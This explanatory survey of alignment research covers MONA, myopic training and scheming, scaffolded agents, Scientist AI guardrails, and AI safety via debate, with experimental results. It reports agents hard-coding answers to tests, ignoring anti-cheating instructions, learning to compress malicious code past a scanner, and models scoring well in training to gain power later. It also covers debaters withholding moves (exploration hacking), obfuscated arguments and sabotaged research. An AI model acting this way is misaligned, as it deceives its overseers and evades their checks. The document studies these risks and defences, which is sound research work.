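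Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to the hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to hack it, as Heath acknowledges, so the absence of hacking is very weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack, and developers won't have examples of a hack that nobody has recognised.

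### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's approval perfectly forecast what the best possible agent would go on to earn. They also prove a more realistic result. If the approval for each step equals what a human expert would earn by taking over afterwards, an agent that maximises immediate reward plus this approval does at least as well as the expert. For example, suppose the expert usually takes a route that earns her 10 in total, but would earn 12 in total if she began with a different first step. A perfect imitator would earn 10, while an agent trained with MONA would take the different first step and earn at least 12.

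Ordinary training can achieve more than MONA, because it can discover plans whose value no overseer would have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be excellent. MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example too pessimistic, since the commentators and Lee Sedol took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would be a good test, because Go has an exact score and researchers could measure the loss in performance directly.

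Lindner was optimistic about research work. He often recognised good proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself, so he expected his feedback could train an agent to be a better researcher than he was. He imagined overseers rating an agent's approach after an hour instead of grading its results after a day. However, he acknowledged that the existing experiments don't resemble how anyone would build a useful programming agent, and said he most wanted to see realistic tests.

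Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to matter when people can no longer rely on noticing and correcting an AI's hacks. They do not recommend it for current systems, because people can usually still do both. In one of their examples, an agent trained to make money finds that it can send ransomware by email, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training when the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't teach the agent to compress the code, because that would not look useful to the overseer.

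A hack that fits within a single step is still possible. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Lindner said this sometimes happened and that a penalty on long programs was meant to discourage it. Outside such experiments, current agents also often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Some ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

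Designers therefore have to decide how long a step should be. Lindner recommended the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. That length would probably shrink as models became more capable, unless overseers also got better at judging what models do. Lindner considered the common practice of training chatbots on ratings of single replies close to MONA, because each step is one reply. This training still rewards flattery, because a model can flatter the rater within a single reply.

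MONA also gives no guarantee against longer hacks. The first step of a hack may earn the best immediate score, and the agent then learns it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a search for hacks, since few harmful long-term plans also look best at every step. But they can't prove that a shorter horizon always means less long-term reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

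### Short-horizon training and short-horizon goals

MONA removes the training incentive for a model to plan beyond the current step, but the model might still have long-term goals for another reason. Hubinger's distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition applies here. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a lasting "character" may pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

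In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how a model could come to care about events after the episode, which he defined as the period over which training actually pushes the model to care about the results of its actions. Developers can get this period wrong. For example, they may think of each conversation as a separate episode while their training method gives an action in one conversation credit for results in the next.

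Carlsmith described two ways a model could develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. In the first, the model develops such a goal before it understands that it is in training. Suppose developers train a model on programming tasks that each last an hour. Within the hour, a model whose goal is working software recommends the same actions as a model whose goal is for this software to work by the end of the hour, so training doesn't distinguish them. The first model may later realise that people are training it, and that a high score now will protect its goal and give it more influence afterwards. In the second, the model already understands its situation, and training produces a long-term goal because that goal motivates the model to score well. Many long-term goals would do this, so training has many chances to produce one.

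Training does discourage long-term goals whenever they make a model give up reward in the current episode. Developers could create such occasions, as with the button that adds 1 to the reward now and subtracts 10 in the next episode. This test works on a model that doesn't recognise it, but one that does may press the button to avoid correction, and developers then couldn't distinguish it from a model with no interest in the future. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that models would perform well in training in order to gain power later, assuming that developers train capable, goal-directed models with fairly standard methods. The estimate is a considered personal judgement, and no experiment directly supports the number.

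*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a small experiment testing whether learners with a one-step objective would exploit effects on later steps. At each step, a learner could cooperate, which lowered its current reward but raised its next reward by more. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate. Yet many did when the researchers added population-based training, a common technique that runs several learners at once and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

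Suppose cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 1 now and raises it by 2 at the next step. A learner that cooperates for ten steps loses 10 and gains 18 within that time. It finishes ahead of a learner that never cooperates, so the outer process copies it. Each learner's objective still covers only one step, but the outer process selects learners by their total reward over the whole run. Some learners cooperated even without this outer process, which suggests that a one-step objective doesn't always produce one-step behaviour. The researchers reduced the problem by moving learners between environments, so that each one inherited the effects of another's choices.

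These learners were tiny and had no long-term goals in any ordinary sense. But a company that compares several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best quarterly results also selects over a long period, whatever horizon it used in training. Hudson's forecasting services that survive because of their records raise the same concern.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the opposing case in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that training on short-term objectives should produce systems with short-term strategies, and that developers can get most of what they want from such systems. A system doesn't need a plan for the next decade to write good programs or prove theorems. They also doubted that long-term planning would give an AI a decisive advantage, because the world is noisy and extra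 intelligence helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. They noted that political and business leaders are not generally the people with the greatest intellectual ability. People equipped with short-term AI tools might therefore be able to compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

The first part of this case is a reasonable default. There is no obvious reason why training would make a model care about next year if that concern never affects its score. The concern might still arise by Carlsmith's first route, because a goal with no time limit may be easier to learn than the same goal with a deadline. No experiment has settled which tendency is stronger in large models. The case also depends on developers continuing to use short-term objectives, and it weakens as they train agents on longer tasks.

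### Chaining short answers into a long project

A model that plans only one answer ahead can still carry out a long project if a simple program, known as a scaffold, calls it repeatedly. The scaffold gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. The scaffold then carries out that step, adds the result to a file of notes, and prompts the model again. The model doesn't need to retain anything between calls, because the notes record the goal and the progress so far. In 2023 the open-source program Auto-GPT ran the language model GPT-4 in such a loop.

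Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the full range of advanced AI abilities from many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. None would need a long-range goal. People could inspect what passes between them and replace any service that performed badly.

Whether an assembly like this stays safe depends partly on how developers train its parts. In the loan task, which chained two calls, MONA kept the first call from passing hidden messages to the second. Rewarding each part only for its own output should therefore make the parts less likely to learn to coordinate. But if developers adjust the parts according to how well the whole project turns out, this is ordinary long-horizon training, however short each answer is.

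The notes passed between calls can carry a bias that readers don't notice. A person who read the loan summaries would have seen a sensible discussion of income and employment. The researchers revealed the bias by comparing summaries of applications that differed in only one respect, but they knew which respect to vary. In a longer chain, each call could pass on a slightly slanted account of the work, and nobody would find the slant by checking one summary at a time.

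A chain can also be dangerous when every part is honest and short-sighted. If the user asks for a plan to take over a competitor's computers, the model can supply the next step each time without caring whether the plan succeeds. The long-term goal is the user's, and the scaffold carries it from one call to the next. A chain can be dangerous in the same way when the user's goal is harmless but badly stated. Myopia keeps the model from working towards a hidden goal of its own across many calls, but it doesn't protect against a goal that somebody has written into the notes or prevent one harmful answer from shaping everything that follows.

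People can pause the loop and approve each step, but if an agent takes a step every ten seconds and a person needs a minute to check each one, the project takes seven times as long, so its owners will want to check fewer steps.

### The commercial pull towards agents

This pressure is the main reason to doubt that companies would be content with oracles. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents can act at once, while a system that only advises has to wait for a person, and that agents can become more intelligent by choosing their own experiments, data and calculations. A company that forbids such choices may therefore end up with an adviser that is weaker as well as slower. Christiano's worry that people with restricted AI advisers would fall behind others also applies here.

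Events since then have mostly supported this prediction. The research organisation METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, around the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. A project of that length would need about 16 separate ratings under Lindner's hour-long steps. That may be affordable for sensitive work, but a company competing on price has a reason to reward the final result instead.

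The incentive to use an agent instead of an oracle varies by task. A pharmaceutical company that has to run clinical trials gains little from an adviser that can act within a second, and when deciding which of two proteins to test, it may want only a well-supported answer. An oracle competes badly with an agent where speed matters and each decision depends on the last, as in defending a computer network.

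The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a way to keep the benefits of prediction without building an agent. One part of the system produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident reply. The researchers would train it to explain observations, including what people say, rather than to imitate or please people.

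Suppose a farmer asks whether irrigation will save a failing crop. The system gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that drought is the cause and 0.3 to disease. Irrigation would save the crop with probability 0.9 if the cause is drought and 0.1 if it is disease. The answer is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Keeping several theories matters most when a less likely one predicts a disaster, because a system that planned with only the most likely theory would ignore that prediction.

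Bengio and colleagues recognise that many companies will build agents regardless, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the system estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This answers part of the commercial objection, since the agent keeps its speed and its owners only need to add a check. The threshold would have to be very low for a busy agent. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result that day is about 10%.

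The 2025 proposal is a research plan, and its safety depends on whether designers can train a powerful predictor that does not also develop goals. The design also cannot prevent someone from turning the predictor into an agent. A short program could query it for which of a hundred possible actions would be most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that action, and repeat the query.

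## How a debate between two AIs is meant to expose errors

Having an overseer approve an AI's work step by step is useful only while the overseer can tell a good step from a bad one. In a debate, a second AI helps the overseer because it is rewarded for showing that the first is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train systems whose work is too difficult for people to assess directly.

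### The rules

Two AIs, conventionally called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A judge, who might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (for example, the winner scores 1 and the loser −1), so each AI can gain only at the other's expense. Developers train the AIs on many such games. One network can play both sides, which keeps the two equally strong. After training, developers can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

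Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because dropping Alaska concedes the game.

Alice and Bob's debate follows one branch of argument to its end, rather than covering every argument for either place and every possible reply. If both sides make the best available move at every turn, the result of that branch shows which answer would have survived all the other branches.

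Each AI chooses its own answer, so both can give the same one if they think it is right. The hope that honesty wins depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test in each setting.

### Finding one false step in ten rounds

Suppose Alice adds up 1,024 invoices and makes a mistake at number 700. Bob, who has done the sum correctly, disputes her total. The judge has no time to add them all up, so Alice must state her running total after the first 512. Bob agrees with it, so the error must come later. Bob disputes her next running total, after 768, so the error lies between invoices 513 and 768.

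Each round halves the disputed stretch, until only invoice 700 is left in the tenth round. The judge adds that invoice to a running total that both sides accept, and sees that Alice's result is wrong.

Alice could also lie about the running totals, but that would only move the error to a different step. Every disputed stretch starts from a total both sides accept and ends at one they dispute, so if Bob is right, her error must be somewhere between them. If her total is right and Bob is lying, he can only lead the judge to a correct step. Doubling the length of a calculation adds only one round, so one of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

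*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a problem's "debate query complexity" as the fewest bits of the debate that a judge can inspect and still decide correctly. If the answer depends on all n input bits, this number grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of n, even if the judge can make random choices. So for such problems the judge must read more as the input grows, but the amount may grow very slowly.

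### What two perfect opponents could prove to a limited judge

Irving and colleagues compare debate with results from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. H can settle harder questions when it receives more statements from Alice and Bob.

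| What the judge hears | The answer to question q is yes if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H accepts q | P |
| One message x from an adviser | some x makes H accept | NP |
| A message from Alice, then a reply from Bob | Alice has a message that makes H accept whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with q | Alice can always make H accept, however Bob plays | PSPACE |

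A single adviser can help a judge with a large sudoku puzzle, because the judge may be unable to solve it but can easily check a completed grid. One adviser is less help when the question is whether the first player can force a win from some position in Go. Showing one winning game proves little, because the loser might have played badly. With two perfect players, the judge can find out by letting them play the game out and counting the score.

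PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, designers can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as this kind of game.

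The result for optimal play assumes that the debaters always find the best move, however long the search would take. It also assumes that the judge applies the rule H without error and never favours a claim because it fits the judge's existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and worry about both assumptions. People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and a debate about advanced mathematics may end in a simple inference full of words the judge doesn't know.

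Training may also fail to settle on good play. Two AIs that have learned to be honest might lose the ability to catch lies, since neither needs it, and lying would then start winning debates again.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Bob could find the faulty invoice because he could work out the correct running total at any point. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when such a check isn't possible. Barnes and Christiano organised debates between people, many on physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

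Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. Bob knows from other evidence that her conclusion is wrong, but neither of them knows which step is false, so he has to challenge one at random. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the judge examines a true step and Alice wins. They would need about 693 debates, each with a new random challenge, for an even chance of finding the false step, and the judge could check all 1,000 steps with little more effort.

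The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest Alice may also need 1,000 steps. A dishonest Bob can then claim that one of them is false without saying which. The two cases look much the same to the judge, who sees a long argument, a vague accusation and a single step that turns out to be fine.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime picks some number X and claims that it has no factor below X and that it has none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, because a judge could learn to reject arguments that depend on factoring. They found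 the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

They also describe how to construct these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has a stock of plausible falsehoods to build on. The debater can do this without knowing where the errors are.

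Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only what that much computing power could verify, which is far less than PSPACE. An expert may be rightly confident of an answer because of long experience but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano made an exception for arguments that fail only if many steps are false, because a random challenge would then have a fair chance of finding a false step.

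### Writing out every step

One repair is to make Alice write out all her reasoning in steps that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Bob reads the whole text and names one step as false, and the judge checks only that step. Bob no longer has to guess, because he can check each of the 1,000 steps in turn. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater does work roughly in proportion to T (strictly, T × log T), while the number of human judgements stays fixed. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debaters and the judge can work within realistic limits.

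People don't always agree, so a step may have only some probability of getting a yes. If Alice reports how a series of these uncertain steps turned out, she can pick outcomes that are each plausible but would almost never occur together, a problem Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018.

The 2023 protocol takes the choice away from her. She states the probability of a yes, and then each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. If the result is no greater than her stated probability, the step counts as a yes. For example, if she states 0.75 and the debaters supply 0.70 and 0.55, the sum is 1.25, which becomes 0.25, so the answer is yes. Neither debater can steer the result as long as the other chooses at random.

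Bob can still object to the stated probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them find one.

The theorem for uncertain judgements requires a limit on how much small differences in opinion can affect the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a procedure K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. For such a procedure, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result brings that probability closer to 1. The number of human ratings grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length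 of the argument.

The number of ratings can be fixed and still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million ratings for one disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, because mathematicians often choose such constants to simplify a proof. In the worst case, K is as large as T and the method saves nothing.

Writing out every step may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an online post, explains that an AI may reach an answer through a short argument that only another AI can follow, while the version people could follow is far too long to produce. If the human version's length were the cube of the AI's, 1,000 steps would become a billion. Designers would therefore like the debaters to write out only the part in dispute, as with the invoices, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

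### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let Alice split up her argument again, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the mistake. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Each round starts with a claim to which Bob has already given a probability p. It then runs as follows.

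1. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, which sets a number a to 1, −1 or 0. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for working out the claim from them.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles each subclaim as true or false. Applying the rule gives m, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
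4. Alice receives a × (m − p), multiplied by a weight that grows from round to round, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks the subclaim to examine in the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. Alice can also earn a small opening reward, and she is more likely to get it the more closely her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Alice is rewarded for exposing Bob's inconsistency. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too high. She splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true for the claim to be true, and Bob now puts the probability of both at 0.36. Before weighting, her expected reward is −1 × (0.36 − 0.9) = 0.54.

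An obfuscated argument no longer gives Alice an advantage. Suppose her main claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, but one is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. These estimates are consistent. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of 0, so Bob can reject her argument without finding the flaw.

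The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. Write d for the number of levels of splitting and ρ for a measure of how fragile the argument is. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is no more fragile than ρ allows, she can expect at least

1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might choose, there is also a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

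(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. If she is right on only 60% of questions, she gets at most 60% of the honest prover's guaranteed reward, plus η.

To prove that this Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with uninformed estimates and correct them wherever Alice could tell them from the true answers. They show that a limited number of corrections is enough, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

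The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory of overseeing stronger AIs should centre on learning.

### Why fragile arguments lose

The protocol can also reject an honest argument. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true, but Bob dishonestly repeats his estimates of 0 for the conclusion and 0.9 for each subclaim. Alice picks any subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, and the judge confirms that the subclaim is true. She earns only 0.1, although Bob was as wrong as he could be about the conclusion. With another level of ten subclaims, he could reduce his error on each to 0.01.

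The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs ten subclaims to all be true has ρ = 10, because if exactly one of them, picked uniformly at random, is always wrong, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong but the conclusion always changes.

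An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much sturdier. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least 17 of the 66, about one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies found that the drug works, one error could overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error with the definition above.

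Stability affects how useful the method is more than how safe it is. If a correct argument is too fragile, Alice loses and people get no answer, but fragility does not help a dishonest Alice. Long mathematical proofs are fragile because one false line can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in a language that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

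Four of the same researchers have since found a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case he wins, or choose a subclaim for the next round. If Alice falsely claims that 66 of the 99 studies are sound and favourable, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her.

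With five levels of such claims, he catches her in at least about one in 1,024 debates. The full set of subclaims would number 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, but about 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching her at least once.

The new guarantee is stronger in two ways. First, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, whereas the estimator in the 2025 protocol may need a different strategy for each prover. Second, the guarantee holds for every question, not only on average over many.

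Li and colleagues also prove a limit on any protocol that can only put questions to human judges and has no information about how they reach their answers. The number of queries such a protocol needs to find a false subclaim grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. For fragile arguments, researchers will therefore have to assume something more about human judgement or the problem.

Such assumptions might even make the opponent unnecessary. Complexity theorists have shown how a weak judge can check the work of a single untrusted adviser on precisely defined problems, but the main results can fail when the answer depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-adviser protocols for computations that depend on human judgement. Li and colleagues describe one recent result that works if the final answer survives errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or if the judgements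 follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition resembles stability, but human judgements seem unlikely to meet the second.

### What a safety case would have to show

Even a perfect debate protocol would not establish that a particular AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else developers would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI for AI research. One copy, an oracle, answers developers' questions. Another copy works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, then developers reset the data centre. The main fear is that the AI will sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results.

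The case depends on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small in use, because developers keep putting the system's work through debates and retraining it on the results.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Nobody can yet support the first claim. A debater that doesn't want people to learn of a good counterargument might never try it in training, and training can't reinforce a move that never occurs. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But they have no reliable method, and they call this a major gap.

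To support the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every argument and every reply to its end and consults a judge each time. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers with far less work, and the theorems on obfuscated arguments are meant to show that it can. The imaginary procedure must also reach true answers, and no theorem covers that. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but biases that judges share would not. A debater might also change a word's meaning between subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion isn't. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano had proposed letting a debater question a separate copy of its opponent that doesn't know which part is in dispute, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this defence.

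The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst, that all ten serve a single plan. The claim then holds if sabotage needs 50 bad actions, but fails if one is enough. The case therefore covers only settings where a few errors do little damage, which probably excludes the most dangerous uses of superhuman systems. They judge the whole argument not strong with current techniques.

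*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers in general for tending to use safety cases to justify a system after building it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it plans for retraining during use and lists three threats (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre), although it works through only the first.

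Another objection applies even if every statement in the debate is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can verify the right claim while the framing of the evidence steers the judge's interpretation. A drug that cuts the risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 can be described as halving the risk or as saving one person in 10,000. Both are accurate, but a judge who hears only one may decide differently. An opponent can supply the other description, but this helps only if the judge can weigh the two sensibly.

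Some questions have no agreed method of judging. Li and colleagues assume that all parties accept, before the debate begins, a simple rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion. For the drug, the rule was to follow the majority of sound studies. No such rule exists for deciding whether doctors should prolong a dying patient's life against the family's wishes. The debaters can establish the prognosis and what the patient said earlier, but people would still disagree about how much weight to give each. The theorems don't apply there, and the reward would go to whichever debater better predicted the judge's own moral views.

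Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgements. They suspect that even within AI research, a good researcher's sense of which project is worth pursuing may be hard to defend step by step. An honest debater could then be right about the best project but have no argument that the judge can check.

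## What debate experiments have found

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play almost perfectly and that judges answer each small question reliably. Experiments show how real debaters and judges behave. In the standard design, researchers give the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge or by picking a judge less skilled than the debaters. The researchers know the correct answer, and they compare how often judges pick it with and without a debate.

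| Comparison | What the judge has to go on | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question and the possible answers | Whether debate adds to what the judge already knows |
| Direct answer with the text | The same, plus the text that only the debaters normally see | How much the judge loses by hearing about the text second-hand |
| Consultancy | One AI arguing for an answer that the researchers assign, which is right half the time | What an opponent adds when the AI is as likely to be wrong as right |
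| Open consultancy | One AI arguing for the answer it chose | What an opponent adds when nobody makes the AI defend a falsehood |

Debate can beat a consultant who has to defend falsehoods half the time and still be no better than letting the judge answer alone.

### Results up to 2024

Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal included a first experiment, in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters with different answers chose which pixels to reveal. According to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the debaters' choices made the judge more accurate. But the debaters could only select evidence, not misdescribe it, so the game left out much of what makes a spoken debate difficult to judge.

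Later experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge. Judges answered more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in the consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

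In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, again hiding the text from the judges, who were both people and weaker models. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that when judges heard from only one consultant, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes.

The consultancy result may be due more to a gullible judge than to consultancy itself. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in the earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right half the time, such a judge can't be right more than 60% of the time, even if every answer it rejects is false. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeated the comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using a better-calibrated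 judge and models they had trained to debate. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved, and training consultants to persuade still didn't make judges more accurate.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Results were mixed when they compared debate with having the judge answer directly, if the judge and debaters had the same information. This suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in the reading tasks shrank once the judge could see the passage too. An AI more capable than its overseers may have the same material they do and simply understand it better.

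### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. In each debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, in which a single AI argued for one answer. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

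Debate's overall lead depends on how often the consultant was wrong. Taken together, the separate figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. A consultant that was right in more than about 70% of cases would therefore have produced more correct verdicts than debate did, if judges had reacted to it in the same way. The study doesn't show that people who already have a mostly reliable AI adviser should replace it with two that disagree.

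Developers who want to train an AI need to know something different: how much it gains by being honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures this by having an agent argue for each side in separate runs and comparing its scores. In Rahman's figures, a consultant persuaded the judge 84% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a difference of 21 points. A debater won 70% of the time with the truth and 30% with a falsehood, a 40-point difference. Debate therefore rewarded honesty about twice as strongly as consultancy did, although judges would have chosen the right answer more often with a mostly truthful consultant.

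Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, whose advantage over the judges was knowledge rather than access to a text the judges couldn't see. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

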